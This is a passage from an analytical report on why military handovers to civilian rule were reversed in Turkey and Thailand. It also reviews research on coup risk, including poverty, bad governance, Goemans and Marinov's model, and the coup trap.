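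The commanders purged the radicals and chose Nihat Erim, a member of parliament from the Republicans' centrist wing, to head a cabinet of technocrats. Four governments served under the commanders' supervision until the 1973 election. These governments put 11 provinces under martial law, closed the Workers' Party and jailed many left-wing intellectuals. On 20 September 1971 parliament amended 35 articles of the constitution, including those on the chief of general staff and the National Security Council. The council, which previously could only inform the cabinet, could now recommend policies to it.

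The generals' influence still had limits. In 1973 Gürler, by then chief of general staff, resigned from the army and took an appointed Senate seat, as Sunay had done. He then stood for president, but parliament refused to elect him and chose a retired admiral, Fahri Korutürk. The commanders did not stage a coup over it, perhaps because Korutürk was acceptable to them.

### The second exit, 1980 to 1983

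By the end of the 1970s, left-wing and right-wing gangs were killing people every day. In December 1979 the commanders sent the president a warning letter, but the parties kept quarrelling, each apparently assuming that the letter was meant for the others. On 12 September 1980 the chief of general staff, Kenan Evren, took power with the support of the whole chain of command. According to JURIST's *Turkish PM suggests change to army law allowing coups* (2010), the army used Article 35 to justify this coup and others.

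Ümit Cizre describes broad public support for the takeover, but *Ideology, context and interest* (Cizre, 2008) also records Demirel's accusation that the commanders had deliberately held back from using their martial-law powers so that the violence would discredit his government. Demirel was not a neutral source, since these men had removed him from office. Still, the killing fell sharply as soon as the army took over, and Babangida later said that Nigeria's coup plotters had similarly waited for frustration to build up.

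The five ruling generals called themselves the Council of National Security, a different body from the National Security Council of 1961. They dissolved parliament and the parties, arrested party leaders and supervised a new constitution. The preamble of the *Constitution of the Republic of Turkey* (1982) describes the coup as an operation "in response to a call from the Turkish Nation". More than 90% of voters approved the constitution in November 1982, after a campaign in which the generals banned criticism of it, whereas nearly four in ten had rejected the first junta's constitution in 1961. The 1982 vote also made Evren president for seven years, with no rival candidate.

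He gained a stronger office than the presidents of the 1960s had. Country Studies' *The Constitution* notes that the 1982 text expanded the president's authority, restricted individual rights and regulated parties more tightly. It also required parties to win a minimum share of the vote to take seats. The cabinet now had to give "priority consideration" to the decisions of the National Security Council, where commanders outnumbered ministers. The president chaired the council, and all four presidents between 1961 and 1989 were former generals or admirals.

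A provisional article also protected the five generals and their officials from prosecution for what they had done in power. Unlike Ghana's clauses, it barred anyone from challenging the junta's laws as unconstitutional. Those laws covered parties, unions and much else, and they continued to bind elected governments after 1983. The Middle East Forum, an American think tank, calls the article a "legal exit guarantee".

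The generals then chose which parties could compete. Another provisional article banned the old party leaders from politics for ten years, and the junta vetted the founders of new parties. One of those it rejected was Erdal İnönü, the physicist son of the man who had defeated Aydemir. Only three parties reached the ballot in November 1983:

- The Nationalist Democracy Party, which a retired general, Turgut Sunalp, led and which the junta favoured.
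- The Populist Party, a moderate left-wing party that the generals expected to be a loyal opposition.
- The Motherland Party of Turgut Özal, who had run the economy for the junta until 1982.

Two days before the vote, Evren warned against Özal on television without naming him. Özal's party won 45% of the vote and 211 of the 400 seats, and Sunalp's came last with 23%.

The generals accepted the result. In 1961 a less surprising election had brought Turkey's army close to another coup, and in Nigeria in 1993 the generals annulled an election they disliked. Evren and his colleagues had much less to fear from losing, because Evren would be president until 1989, the council's powers were in the constitution, and the courts could not strike down the junta's laws. Özal was also a fairly safe winner, since he had worked for them and broadly agreed with their economic policy. Cizre describes an understanding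 between Özal's conservatives and the army, under which the civilians managed politics and implicitly agreed not to question the military's role.

### The meeting of 28 February 1997

The army used the National Security Council against the government of Necmettin Erbakan, whose politics it opposed. His Islamist Welfare Party came first in the 1995 election. Leading officers helped arrange a coalition of two centre-right parties to keep it out, but the coalition soon collapsed. In June 1996 Erbakan became prime minister in partnership with Tansu Çiller's True Path Party.

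Erbakan promoted religious observance and closer ties with Muslim countries. Early in 1997 the Welfare Party mayor of Sincan, a suburb of Ankara, and the Iranian ambassador made speeches there in support of Islamic law, and the army sent tanks through the suburb. On 28 February the commanders used the National Security Council's regular meeting to present Erbakan with a list of measures against what they called creeping Islamisation. President Demirel, whom the army had removed as prime minister in 1971 and 1980, chaired the meeting.

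Erbakan signed the measures in March but did not carry them out fast enough for the generals, who kept up the pressure through public statements and their allies among judges, journalists and business groups. On 29 April the general staff announced, without consulting the government, a new defence doctrine that ranked Islamic activism and Kurdish separatism above foreign threats. Members of parliament left Çiller's party, and Erbakan resigned on 18 June. In January 1998 the Constitutional Court closed the Welfare Party and banned Erbakan from politics for five years.

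No single step was clearly illegal, which is why Powell and Thyne leave the case off their list of coups. The constitution required the commanders to attend the council and required the cabinet to give priority to its decisions. Still, the tanks in Sincan were a reminder that the army could seize power, as it had in 1960 and 1980. A Turkish admiral later called the episode a "postmodern coup". Cizre thinks the generals had less and less need for a coup of the old kind because they were accepted as critics of every government.

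### Did the settlement let the army leave or help it return?

The two exits give some support to the view that these institutions made it possible for the army to leave office. Gürsel agreed to elections once he could expect to stay on as president, and the generals of 1983 could accept losing an election. Fearon and Francois make a similar argument, that an army hands over power only if it keeps something civilians cannot easily take. It is harder to say how much each provision mattered. Esen thinks splits in the junta drove the first exit, and the lifetime senators would probably have left office even without their seats, since the Armed Forces Union had already become more powerful than they were.

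Others argue that the same institutions kept bringing the army back. Kuru (2012) blames the army's tutelage over politics and its frequent interventions for Turkey's failure to consolidate its democracy. Esen lists *The anatomy of the Turkish Military's political autonomy* (1997), which Cizre published under an earlier surname, Sakallioğlu, among the works that claim the army gained new privileges after each coup. ASSAM, a Turkish think tank, claims in *Article 35 Must Be Contemporary* (2013) that Article 35 encouraged officers to plot and gave them an excuse. AP's *Turkey redefines armed forces' duties* (2013) reports only that generals cited the rule to justify their takeovers, which is easier to show.

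The law made much less difference to some removals than to others:

- In 1960 the army had neither the council nor the 1961 constitution, and it overthrew Menderes anyway.
- In 1971 the commanders relied on the radio and the memory of 1960. The council played little visible part, although having a former general as president helped them.
- In 1980 they had the council and still sent in troops.
- In 1997 the council was essential. Without it the generals would have had to issue another memorandum or stage a coup, and both would have been harder to present as lawful.

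So "lawful and cheap" describes the 1997 intervention well but the earlier removals poorly. The institutions probably affected how the army intervened more than whether it could. After the 1983 handover, the army waited longer to act than after either earlier one, and it did not take office when it intervened. Three handovers are too few to show that the 1982 settlement caused this. Another possible reason is that Turkey wanted to join the European Union, which would not admit a country under military rule.

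Cizre argues that politicians who expect the army to remove them have little reason to attempt reforms whose benefits come slowly. They are more likely to hand out jobs and contracts to keep their supporters while they can, and the resulting waste and corruption give the officers their next reason to intervene. If she is right, Turkey's bad governments were partly a result of the army's power, so poor government and the army's continued ability to intervene are not wholly separate explanations for its return to power.

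Civilians had chances to reduce that power. In 1990, as an opposition leader, Demirel demanded that the chief of general staff rank below the defence minister, as in other democracies. Two years later, as prime minister, he let his own party's deputies reject a bill in committee that would have made this change. They defeated it again eight months later. His successor, Çiller, praised the army in public and followed its wishes when she appointed the chief of general staff. She said she had been accused of relying on the military, and asked which politician anywhere had come to power by quarrelling with the army.

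## Why have Thailand's handovers kept being undone?

Thailand's officers were slower than Turkey's to write their influence into law. They left office in 1992 with few formal privileges and stayed out for fourteen years. They left again in early 2008, after taking control of their own promotions, and retook power six years later. By 2019 they had a constitution that let the leader of the latest coup hold an election and remain prime minister.

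### May 1992 and the reforms that followed

The coup of 23 February 1991 removed an elected prime minister, Chatichai Choonhavan. General Suchinda, one of its leaders, had promised not to seek the premiership but took it anyway. In May 1992, troops fired on crowds demanding his resignation. *Thailand*, Prajak Kongkirati's (2024) short history of the country's politics, gives the official death toll as 44, but some other counts are more than twice as high. King Bhumibol intervened to stop the bloodshed, and Suchinda resigned.

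The army had done better under an earlier compromise. The 1978 constitution paired an elected House with an appointed Senate and did not require the prime minister to win a seat. General Prem Tinsulanonda governed from 1980 to 1988 without contesting an election or joining a party. But elections also brought businessmen into government, and by the 1990s they had more influence over the state than officers did. The 1991 coup interrupted this shift only briefly.

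The reform movement that grew out of May 1992 mostly targeted elected politicians rather than the army. In Prajak's account, journalists, academics and the urban middle class blamed Thailand's troubles on provincial politicians who bought votes and formed weak coalitions. The constitution of October 1997, which parliament passed three months after a financial crisis began, reflected those worries. It let voters elect the Senate directly for the first time, created an Election Commission that could disqualify candidates for fraud, and introduced voting rules that favoured large parties and stable governments.

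The reformers did much less about the army's legal powers. In an opinion piece for Prachatai English, a Thai news site, the exiled activist Tattep Ruangprapaikitseree describes the Martial Law Act of 1914, which no civilian government repealed. Without asking the cabinet or parliament, the army can use it to detain people without charge and censor communications, and only the king or the army can end martial law. Civilians had some control over the army's budget and promotions. Parliament cut defence spending after the 1997 crisis, though the generals regained much of it after the next coup. The defence minister had a say over senior promotions, and a strong prime minister could use that to build a following in the army.

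### Thaksin and the coup of 2006

Thaksin Shinawatra, a former police officer who had made a fortune in telecommunications, was the first prime minister strong enough to try. His Thai Rak Thai party won the 2001 election on promises of cheap health care, village loan funds and debt relief for farmers. In 2005 it won by a landslide and governed without coalition partners. The 1997 rules, which were meant to produce strong governments, had produced one that the old elite could not control.

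Thaksin made his cousin Chaiyasit Shinawatra army chief in 2003 and favoured men he had known at the military preparatory school, where each year's class forms a network that can last a whole career. This favouritism gave officers outside his circle a personal reason to want him gone. By 2006 the army chief was General Sonthi Boonyaratglin, who by most accounts moved officers loyal to Thaksin out of commands near Bangkok about two months before the coup. Thaksin's influence at the top of the army did not extend far enough down the ranks to protect him.

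The crisis began in January 2006, when Thaksin's family sold its shares in his company to a Singaporean fund for $1.88 billion and legally paid no tax. Protesters led by the media owner Sondhi Limthongkul and the major general Chamlong Srimuang demanded that Thaksin resign and that the king appoint a replacement. He called a snap election for April. The main opposition parties boycotted it, and his party won 460 of the 500 seats.

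On 25 April the king told senior judges that the election might not have been correct and asked the courts to work together to resolve the crisis. Two weeks later the Constitutional Court annulled the result, ruling that the position of the voting booths had violated voters' privacy. The government set a new election for 15 October. On 19 September, while Thaksin was abroad, Sonthi sent tanks and troops into Bangkok.

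Prajak thinks this was the first Thai coup meant to stop an election, since earlier ones had settled quarrels among officers or removed a government. The timing supports this view, because Thaksin would almost certainly have won again. Prajak attributes the coup to an alliance between the army and a network of royalist judges, officials and businessmen around the palace. Sonthi's junta gave the premiership to Surayud Chulanont, a former army chief who sat on the king's Privy Council and had clashed with Thaksin.

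### What the army took with it in 2008

The junta governed for fifteen months. It tried to remove Thaksin's party, Thai Rak Thai, before the next election, and constitutional judges dissolved the party in May 2007. A new constitution, which voters approved that year, made nearly half the Senate's seats appointed and confirmed the coup leaders' amnesty. Tattep says almost every constitution written after a Thai coup has contained such an amnesty, which has taught officers that they can seize power without risking prison.

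The Defence Act of 2008 was probably more useful to the army. The junta's appointed legislature passed it before leaving, and it moved power over promotions from the defence minister to a Defence Council that generals dominate. Whoever chooses the commanders has considerable influence over which orders the troops near the capital receive. Nigeria's President Shagari had the right to choose his generals but mostly failed to use it, while Thai ministers lost that right in 2008. Another law from the same year, the Internal Security Act, gave a permanent role in domestic security to a command that formally belongs to the prime minister's office but answers largely to the army.

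The Defence Act is an ordinary law that any parliamentary majority could try to amend, so its text alone doesn't easily explain why it has survived since 2008. Tattep thinks civilian cabinets put their own survival first and avoided any reform that might provoke the generals. Fearon and Francois argued that an army's written protections are weak unless it holds something civilians would have to take by force. The Thai case fits that argument if we add that civilians may not even try to change the law while they expect the army to resist.

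### From the court rulings of 2008 to the coup of 2014

Thaksin's allies regrouped as the People's Power Party, won the election of December 2007 and made Samak Sundaravej prime minister. In September 2008 the Constitutional Court removed Samak for appearing on a television cooking show while in office, which the judges treated as working for a company. The party and its partners replaced him with Somchai Wongsawat, Thaksin's brother-in-law.

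The judges could remove a prime minister, but the House still chose the next one. In December, after protesters known as the Yellow Shirts had occupied Bangkok's airport, the court dissolved the ruling party. According to Prajak, military leaders then forced some of Thaksin's allies to switch sides and vote for Abhisit Vejjajiva, the opposition leader. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report Thailand* (2026) adds that members of the Privy Council helped to form the new coalition. The army did not stage a coup, but the court would probably not have changed the government without its help.

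Thaksin's supporters, the Red Shirts, came to Bangkok in 2009 and 2010 to demand an election. The army cleared them from the city centre in May 2010, and at least 90 people died in the clashes that spring. That was about twice the official toll of 1992, yet neither the army nor the prime minister had to retreat. Prajak points out that the prime ministers who fell after the killings of 1973 and 1992 were soldiers, whereas a civilian government ordered the 2010 crackdown and stayed in power. The army's long withdrawal after 1992 therefore probably owed as much to the king's intervention and Suchinda's visible responsibility as to the number of deaths.

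Abhisit lost the July 2011 election to the Pheu Thai Party, the successor to Thaksin's earlier party, which won 265 seats under Thaksin's sister Yingluck. Both sides accepted the result, and politics stayed fairly calm for two years. Then, in November 2013, the House suddenly passed an amnesty for offences in political conflicts since 2004. The bill covered Thaksin, but also protest leaders and the army commanders involved in the crackdown. Many Red Shirts opposed it as well. Because the commanders would have gained from the bill, fear of prosecution is unlikely to explain the coup they staged six months later.

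Huge crowds led by Suthep Thaugsuban, the deputy head of Abhisit's party, demanded that an unelected "People's Council" reform the country before the next election. Yingluck called an election for 2 February 2014. Suthep's followers blocked polling stations, affecting six million voters. In March the Constitutional Court annulled the election, and in May it removed Yingluck from office. The army declared martial law under the 1914 act, and on 22 May its chief, General Prayut Chan-ocha, took power.

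Prayut justified the coup as a way to end the violence. Prajak accepts that street conflict was one motive but adds that Thaksin's party kept winning elections, and that the king was old and ill and the army wanted to be in charge when he died. Nobody outside the high command can rank these motives with confidence, but the junta stayed in power through the succession in 2016 and for more than two years afterward.

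### How the 2014 junta avoided a handover

The officers who took power in 2014 had seen Thaksin's allies return to office within weeks after the army last gave up power, and they planned more carefully. Prajak calls the 2006 coup a royalist coup that the army carried out, and the 2014 coup one "of the army by the army", and his figures support the distinction.

| | Junta of 2006 | Junta of 2014 |
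|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Surayud, who had not joined the coup | Prayut, the coup leader |
| Other military ministers | 2 | 12 in the whole cabinet |
| Soldiers' share of the appointed legislature | 26% | 58% |
| Time until the next general election | 15 months | Nearly 5 years |
| Senate after the election | Nearly half appointed | All 250 members appointed by the junta |
| Prime minister after the election | Samak, an ally of Thaksin | Prayut |

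Officers also joined the boards of 40 state enterprises, twice as many as before the coup, and generals chaired 16 of them. These seats provide the kind of direct income that makes leaving office worthwhile in Fearon and Francois's model.

The junta's main safeguard was the Senate. Under the 2017 constitution, the 250 senators sat for five years and voted with the 500 elected members of the House to choose the prime minister. Six seats went to the heads of the security forces, and the junta said that including them would prevent future coups. Babangida had similarly hoped that giving Abacha a cabinet seat would prevent a coup in Nigeria. The junta may have been sincere, since officers who can choose the prime minister have less need to overthrow him.

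Under the 2017 constitution, a candidate for prime minister needed 376 of the 750 votes in parliament. If all 250 senators backed the junta's candidate, that candidate needed only 126 elected members, about a quarter of the House, while a rival with no Senate support needed 376, just over three-quarters. No party had won that many seats since the 2006 coup. The 1978 constitution had given appointed senators a similar temporary power, a vote on no-confidence motions for its first four years, but the 2017 constitution let them vote on who became prime minister.

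A new voting system reduced Pheu Thai's advantage further. Each voter cast one vote, which counted for both a local candidate and that candidate's party. The party's national vote determined its total number of seats, and party-list seats made up the difference between that total and the number of districts it had won. A party that won many districts, as Pheu Thai did, could end up with no list seats.

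In the election of 24 March 2019, Pheu Thai won 136 seats and the new Palang Pracharat party, which backed Prayut, won 115. The two largest parties that opposed him won about 14 million votes together, compared with 8.4 million for Palang Pracharat. But Palang Pracharat formed a coalition of about twenty parties, and Prayut won the joint vote by 500 to 244, with about half his votes coming from senators.

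Prayut therefore seems to have had a narrow majority in the House as well, but the Senate probably still made a difference, because the small parties chose their side knowing that he could hardly lose and that his opponents could hardly win. Only he could offer them ministries and budgets.

That October, King Vajiralongkorn, who had succeeded his father in 2016, moved the 1st and 11th Infantry Regiments from the army's chain of command to his own. The transfer gave elected ministers no control over them. Prajak says these Bangkok units have historically mattered most to the success of coups, and he fears that direct royal control makes unlawful intervention more likely. It could also make it harder for generals to stage a coup without the king's approval.

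### When judges and senators did the work

Courts and appointed bodies have removed more Thai prime ministers and parties since 2006 than soldiers have.

| Date | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | The Constitutional Court annulled the April election | The army struck before the new vote |
| May 2007 | Constitutional judges dissolved Thai Rak Thai and banned 111 executives for five years | Its successor won the December election |
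| September 2008 | The court removed Samak | Somchai took over |
| December 2008 | The court dissolved the People's Power Party and banned 109 executives for five years | Abhisit took over, with the army's help |
| March and May 2014 | The court annulled the February election, then removed Yingluck | The army staged a coup |
| March 2019 | The court dissolved Thai Raksa Chart, an ally of Thaksin, for nominating the king's sister as prime minister | Thaksin's side went into the election one party short |
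| February 2020 | The court dissolved Future Forward, a young reformist party, over a loan from its leader, and banned its executives for ten years | Students protested nationwide, and Move Forward replaced the party |
| July 2023 | Senators blocked Move Forward's candidate for prime minister | Pheu Thai formed a government with pro-military parties |
| August 2024 | The court dissolved Move Forward, banned its executives for ten years, and removed Prime Minister Srettha Thavisin | The People's Party replaced Move Forward, and Thaksin's daughter Paetongtarn became prime minister |

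The events of 2023 show most clearly how these bodies could replace a coup. Move Forward, which had promised to reform the army and the monarchy, won 151 seats. Pheu Thai won 141, while Palang Pracharat and Prayut's new party won 76 between them. Move Forward formed an eight-party alliance to make its leader, Pita Limjaroenrat, prime minister. The two largest members, Move Forward and Pheu Thai, had 292 seats, 84 short of the 376 votes needed, and most senators refused to make up the difference. They described Move Forward as a threat to nation, religion and monarchy.

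Pheu Thai then left the alliance and formed a government with the parties of the men who had overthrown it in 2014. Thaksin came home from exile in August 2023, and the king reduced his eight-year sentence to one year. Prajak reads this as a bargain between Thaksin and the old elite. Neither side has admitted to one, but the timing makes it likely.

The 2023 change of government marks a handover better than the 2019 election does, though the handover was incomplete because pro-military parties sat in the new cabinet. Chambers (2024) notes that the October 2024 military reshuffle was the first full annual reshuffle under a civilian government in eleven years.

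Many judges probably shared the generals' view of who should govern, but it is less clear that they took orders from them. Bertelsmann Stiftung calls this use of the courts "lawfare" and says they have consistently favoured royalist interests since 2006. The junta also had a hand in choosing the present judges. But the first of these rulings came before either junta, and some of the defendants probably did break rules. For example, Thai law limited each donor to giving a party 10 million baht a year, and the judges decided that the loan to Future Forward was a disguised gift. Even so, the punishment was far out of proportion to the offence.

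The rulings also had limits, because voters repeatedly moved to the next version of a dissolved party and a court could not appoint a successor to the prime minister it removed. The generals secured a successor in 2008 by pressing members of the House, and in 2014 by force. Between 2019 and 2024 the Senate did this lawfully. That was much easier for the army than a coup, because soldiers stayed in barracks and foreign governments had less to object to.

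The Senate's power to vote on the prime minister expired in 2024, when a new chamber of 200 members replaced the junta's appointees. Candidates from 20 sectors of society, such as education and industry, chose the new senators from among themselves, without a public vote. Many of the winners supported Bhumjaithai, a conservative royalist party. The Senate still confirms the judges of the Constitutional Court and the members of the Election Commission, so Bhumjaithai gained influence over the bodies that can ban its rivals.

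In September 2026 the Election Commission accused 26 sitting senators of colluding to rig the Senate election, according to *More than 20 Thai senators accused of election fraud*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. An earlier inquiry had recommended action against 229 people, including Bhumjaithai executives, but the commission pursued only 77. Its chairman said the evidence against office holders was not credible enough, according to The Thaiger's *Election Commission refers 77 people in Senate election probe*. Bhumjaithai's leaders deny any involvement, and the Supreme Court has yet to try the case.

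### The border war and the election of 2026

Thai and Cambodian troops fought along their disputed border in July and December 2025. The dispute also led the Constitutional Court to remove Paetongtarn that August, after a leaked telephone call in which she criticised a Thai army commander to Cambodia's former leader, Hun Sen. Anutin Charnvirakul, the leader of Bhumjaithai, replaced her as prime minister.

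The fighting also helped the army politically. In *Thailand's Post-Authoritarian Praetorianism*, Ganjanakhundee (2025), who advises a parliamentary committee on military affairs, argues that it let officers answer critics who had asked why Thailand needed a military at all. The conflict may have reassured soldiers about their budgets, as a lasting foreign threat does in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, but it also made civilian control of the army harder to argue for.

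Bhumjaithai then won the election of 8 February 2026, the first time this century that a clearly royalist party had come first. With 89% of the votes counted, partial results gave it 196 of the 500 seats, against 109 for the People's Party and 80 for Pheu Thai (Infobae, *Los resultados parciales de las elecciones dan el triunfo al gobernante Partido*, 2026). Pongsudhirak writes in *Thailand's Royalist Right Turn* that the "old guard is back in power", this time through an election. He expects the government to last its full term but warns of a backlash if the economy stays weak.

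If he is right, the absence of a coup since 2014 is weak evidence that the army has accepted civilian rule. The elected government of 2026 has given the generals few reasons to act. A government that wanted to dismantle the Defence Act would be a much better test, but the Senate and the courts have so far kept any such government from taking office.

### Who will write the next constitution?

On election day, about 60% of voters also voted for a new constitution, and 32% voted against. The Constitutional Court had required this vote before drafting could begin (Nation Thailand, *EC explains six steps for Feb 8 referendum vote*, 2026). AsiaOne's *What happens after Thailand voted to scrap its constitution* reports that two more referendums are to follow, one on the drafting process and one on the finished text, and that experts expect the whole process to take at least two years.

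Since then, the dispute has been about who will write the new constitution. Bhumjaithai supports having one but wants to leave the provisions on the monarchy alone. In June 2026 it withdrew its support from a Pheu Thai proposal that would have given the public more say in choosing the drafters. According to Thai Examiner's *Civil society groups launch move to push a public amendment option* (2026), activists then began collecting 50,000 signatures for a fully elected drafting assembly and threatened to campaign for a "no" vote if the politicians' version did not change who held power.

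The judges have also limited voters' role in writing a new constitution. Three members of the Constitutional Court told a House committee in private that voters could elect the whole constitution-drafting assembly but not the smaller committee that drafts the text, according to Prachatai's *ตุลาการศาล รธน. ชี้ ปชช.เลือกตั้ง สสร.ได้ 100%* (2026). An amendment also needs the votes of at least a third of the Senate. This gives senators a veto much like the one Myanmar's officers had through their reserved seats, though a junta no longer chooses Thailand's senators.

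### Generals still choose generals

Control of promotions has changed least. In 2023 Pheu Thai promised to reduce the number of generals, make military service voluntary and make defence spending more transparent, but Tattep says it shelved or diluted these plans after allying with pro-military parties. Chambers (2021) had already found that people had proposed reforms in almost every area, but few if any had happened.

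In May 2026 the House debated a government bill to reorganise the defence ministry. Some members wanted to cut the Defence Council from 21 members to seven and let the minister rely on advisers. The minister, Lieutenant General Adun Bunthamcharoen, a former army region commander, rejected the idea. He argued that national security was no place for trial and error and that no one person should decide alone, according to MGR Online's *"บิ๊กดุลย์" แจง 2 ร่างกม.* (2026). The argument against one-man control is reasonable, and Thaksin's promotion of his cousin gives it some support, but a council could share decisions widely without a majority of generals.

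The government also let an opposition-backed bill lapse that would have sent soldiers accused of crimes or corruption to civilian courts. Khaosod's *"เชตวัน" ผิดหวัง รัฐบาล ปัดตก "พ.ร.บ.ธรรมนูญศาลทหาร"* (2026) quotes Chetawan Tueprakhon, a People's Party member, who doubted military judges could be independent when they and the prosecutors work for the same ministry. The government's own bill makes smaller changes, such as letting civilian victims bring criminal cases in military courts and allowing some appeals.

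The army has shrunk a little. The defence ministry told a budget committee in July 2026 that it had cut 10,274 posts, according to Thai PBS's *ปลัด กห.แจงงบปี 70* (2026). The cuts save money but probably do little to prevent coups, since Nigeria's army shrank by more than half and still overthrew governments. Fulcrum's *Thailand’s Defence Budget* reports that the cabinet kept defence spending at about its previous level despite austerity elsewhere, and interprets this as a sign that the cabinet increasingly defers to the military.

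Networks of preparatory-school classmates matter as much as they did under Thaksin, but they now benefit the army chief, General Pana Klaeoplodtuk. Political Prisoners in Thailand's *Monarchy, police and military* (2026) summarises a paper by Chambers, which finds that Pana's classmates hold a growing share of senior posts. They include the defence minister and the secretary-general of the National Security Council, both nominally civilian jobs. Chambers concludes that the armed forces remain highly autonomous from elected officials. Pana must retire on 30 September 2027, and unless parliament changes the Defence Act before then, generals will largely choose his successor.

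## Was retained force the cause, or poverty, bad government and habit?

Almost every state has an army that could seize its capital, but few armies try, so the troops these four armies kept cannot fully explain their coups. *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (Belkin and Schofer, 2003) counts 75 coups and attempts between 1986 and 2000, about five a year. It adds that in a country like the United States a coup would be very unlikely however much the soldiers disliked the government.

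Retained force could still be a necessary condition. Goemans and Marinov (2011), in *Electoral Reversals*, a draft paper, have a simple model that shows how it might combine with other causes. A plotter attempts a coup if

$$\alpha V \;\geq\; t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance that the coup succeeds, $V$ is what he expects to gain from power, and $t$ is what he gets if he leaves the present government alone. He gains nothing if the coup fails. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that $\alpha$ is 0.5, $V$ is 0.8 and $t$ is 0.45. A coup is then worth 0.4, so he does not attempt one. He would if worse government lowered $t$ to 0.35, if new oil money raised $V$ to 0.95, or if his chance of success rose to 0.6. But if $\alpha$ were only 0.1, a coup could never be worth more than 0.1, and even a very bad government would be fairly safe from him.

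So the rival explanations are compatible. Bad government lowers $t$. Poverty may raise $\alpha$, because a weak state is easier to seize. Past coups may raise $\alpha$ too, because officers learn from them how to seize power. It is hard to find out which of these changed before each reversal.

The number of soldiers probably matters little. Belkin and Schofer left army size out of their measure of coup risk because most scholars doubt that it is linked to coups. This fits Nigeria, whose shrinking army still overthrew two governments.

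### Poverty

Coups happen mostly in poor countries. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found that a government's chance of falling to a coup depended strongly on national income. According to The Globalist, one classic study found that each doubling of income per head cut the probability of a successful coup by 40% to 70%, depending on the region.

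Goemans and Marinov found a smaller effect. They estimated the yearly likelihood of a successful coup separately for 1960–1990 (2,103 country-years) and 1991–2001 (1,218 country-years). The table converts their coefficients into odds, holding the other factors constant.

| Characteristic of the country | Odds of a coup, 1960–1990 | Odds of a coup, 1991–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head twice as high | About 20% lower | About 30% lower |
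| An electoral democracy | No clear difference | About 80% lower |
| Faster economic growth | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| More dependent on Western aid | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| A history of coups | Higher, and the strongest predictor | Higher, and the strongest predictor |

Part of the gap between the two income estimates may come from the last row. Poor countries have usually had more coups, so a calculation that includes both poverty and past coups attributes some of poverty's effect to past coups.

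Poverty can help explain why Ghana and Nigeria had coups when France and Britain mostly did not. It explains much less about whether a particular handover lasted, because income changes slowly. Ghana was about as poor in 1970, when Busia was in office, as in 1972, when soldiers removed him. Thailand was much richer in 2014 than in 1992, yet the army overthrew the elected government in 2014 and not the one that took office in 1992.

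Handovers are also hard to compare by income, because nearly all of them happen in poor countries. Goemans and Marinov report an average income of $1,404 per head in countries that had had a coup and were still waiting for a competitive election, against $5,235 for all countries in their data. They suspect this is why they found no link between income and how soon an election followed a coup.

### Bad government

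Coup leaders nearly always blame the government they overthrow, and in Ghana and Nigeria many of their complaints were true. But the cross-national evidence that bad government causes coups is weaker than their speeches suggest. Goemans and Marinov found no clear link between recent growth and coups in either period. *Coup Traps* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2005), a preliminary draft on Africa, found that economic factors mattered but that the usual measures of grievance, such as political repression and inequality, did not. According to *The Globalist*, however, recent growth matters as well as the level of income, and Geddes reports that most specialists agree that slumps help bring down governments.

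Belkin and Schofer's distinction between structural causes and triggers may reconcile these findings. Structural causes change slowly and make coups possible, while triggers are the short-term crises that set off a particular coup. They class seven of the 21 causes of coups they collected from the literature purely as triggers, including economic crises and officers' personal grievances, and five as a mixture. They think triggers have no effect in a country without structural risk. On this view, a strike or a rigged election would lead to a coup in Nigeria but not in Sweden, and averaging across all countries would hide the triggers' effect.

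Bad government therefore explains when coups happen better than where they happen. This fits Babangida's claim that his group waited until the public was frustrated.

Some political scientists blame coups more on bad institutions than on bad policies. Lehoucq (2026), in *The Coup Trap in Latin America*, summarises his book on more than 320 coups and attempts in 18 countries between 1900 and 2014, slightly less than half of which removed the president. He argues that the formal and informal rules of political competition decide whether a country keeps having coups. His statistical model correctly predicts 80% of the successful coups. Half of those it misses came early in the twentieth century, when officers were reviving the coup, and the other half grew out of severe conflicts between presidents and legislatures.

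The 80% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the model predicted a coup that never came. Lehoucq says these false alarms reveal an "atmosphere of crisis", a widespread expectation that an unpopular president will not last. He may be right, since case studies led him to this reading. But he treats both the coups his model missed and those it wrongly predicted as consistent with his theory, so this evidence could hardly have counted against it.

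His account of the countries that escaped is more useful here. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian coalitions survived attempts to remove them and then negotiated elections that both sides could accept. In Mexico and Nicaragua, rulers purged their rivals from the security forces, bought off or exiled civilian opponents, and built lasting dictatorships. Only Costa Rica later abolished its army, so a country could escape the trap while keeping an army that could stage a coup.

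*Coups* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, also looks for structural conditions. It extends selectorate theory, which explains politics by how many supporters a ruler must reward to stay in power. Coups are more likely when the economy performs badly, and when the group of supporters is small or medium-sized, because its members then gain least from belonging to it. A new civilian government that needs both voters and generals might have a group of this size, though that is an inference from the theory.

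### How often do soldiers come back after a handover?

None of the statistical studies described here reports what share of the civilian governments that took over from juntas were later overthrown by soldiers, which would be the most useful figure for this question.

Goemans and Marinov come close. They found that competitive elections followed within five years of 25% of the 167 coups between 1960 and 1990, and 74% of the 43 coups between 1991 and 2004. Among the elections for which they had information, the coup leader was out of power after 78% of the earlier ones and 76% of the later ones. That makes about 65 elections, many of which must have been handovers in the sense used here. But their analysis of these cases doesn't cover what happened to the winners after the election.

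*Military withdrawal from politics* (Maniruzzaman, 1987) compares armies that left office. It was published before both Thai handovers and the Nigerian handover of 1993, and before Western governments changed how they treated coups.

That change may have been large. Goemans and Marinov argue that after the Cold War the United States and the European Union began to make aid depend on elections. After 1991, Western aid fell by 20% on average in the year of a coup, which it had not done before. Under coup-installed rulers, a country's estimated chance of holding a competitive election in a given year was 12% if it depended very little on aid and 30% if it depended on aid very heavily. In their model, this pressure lowers $V$, because a coup leader who must soon hold elections gains less from taking power. Coups could therefore become rarer even if the armies kept the same weapons.

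It also means any reversal rate from before 1990 would be a poor guide to handovers today. The nine reversals described earlier don't provide a usable rate either, because they come from countries selected for having had reversals.

### Does one coup cause the next?

The coup trap is the pattern in which one coup makes another more likely. The recurrence of coups in the same countries is one of the best-supported findings in this field, but its causes are much less clear. *The Coup Trap* (Brosio, 2025) describes two processes. Some states have lasting features, such as low income, that keep their risk high until those features change, and each coup may itself raise the risk of another.

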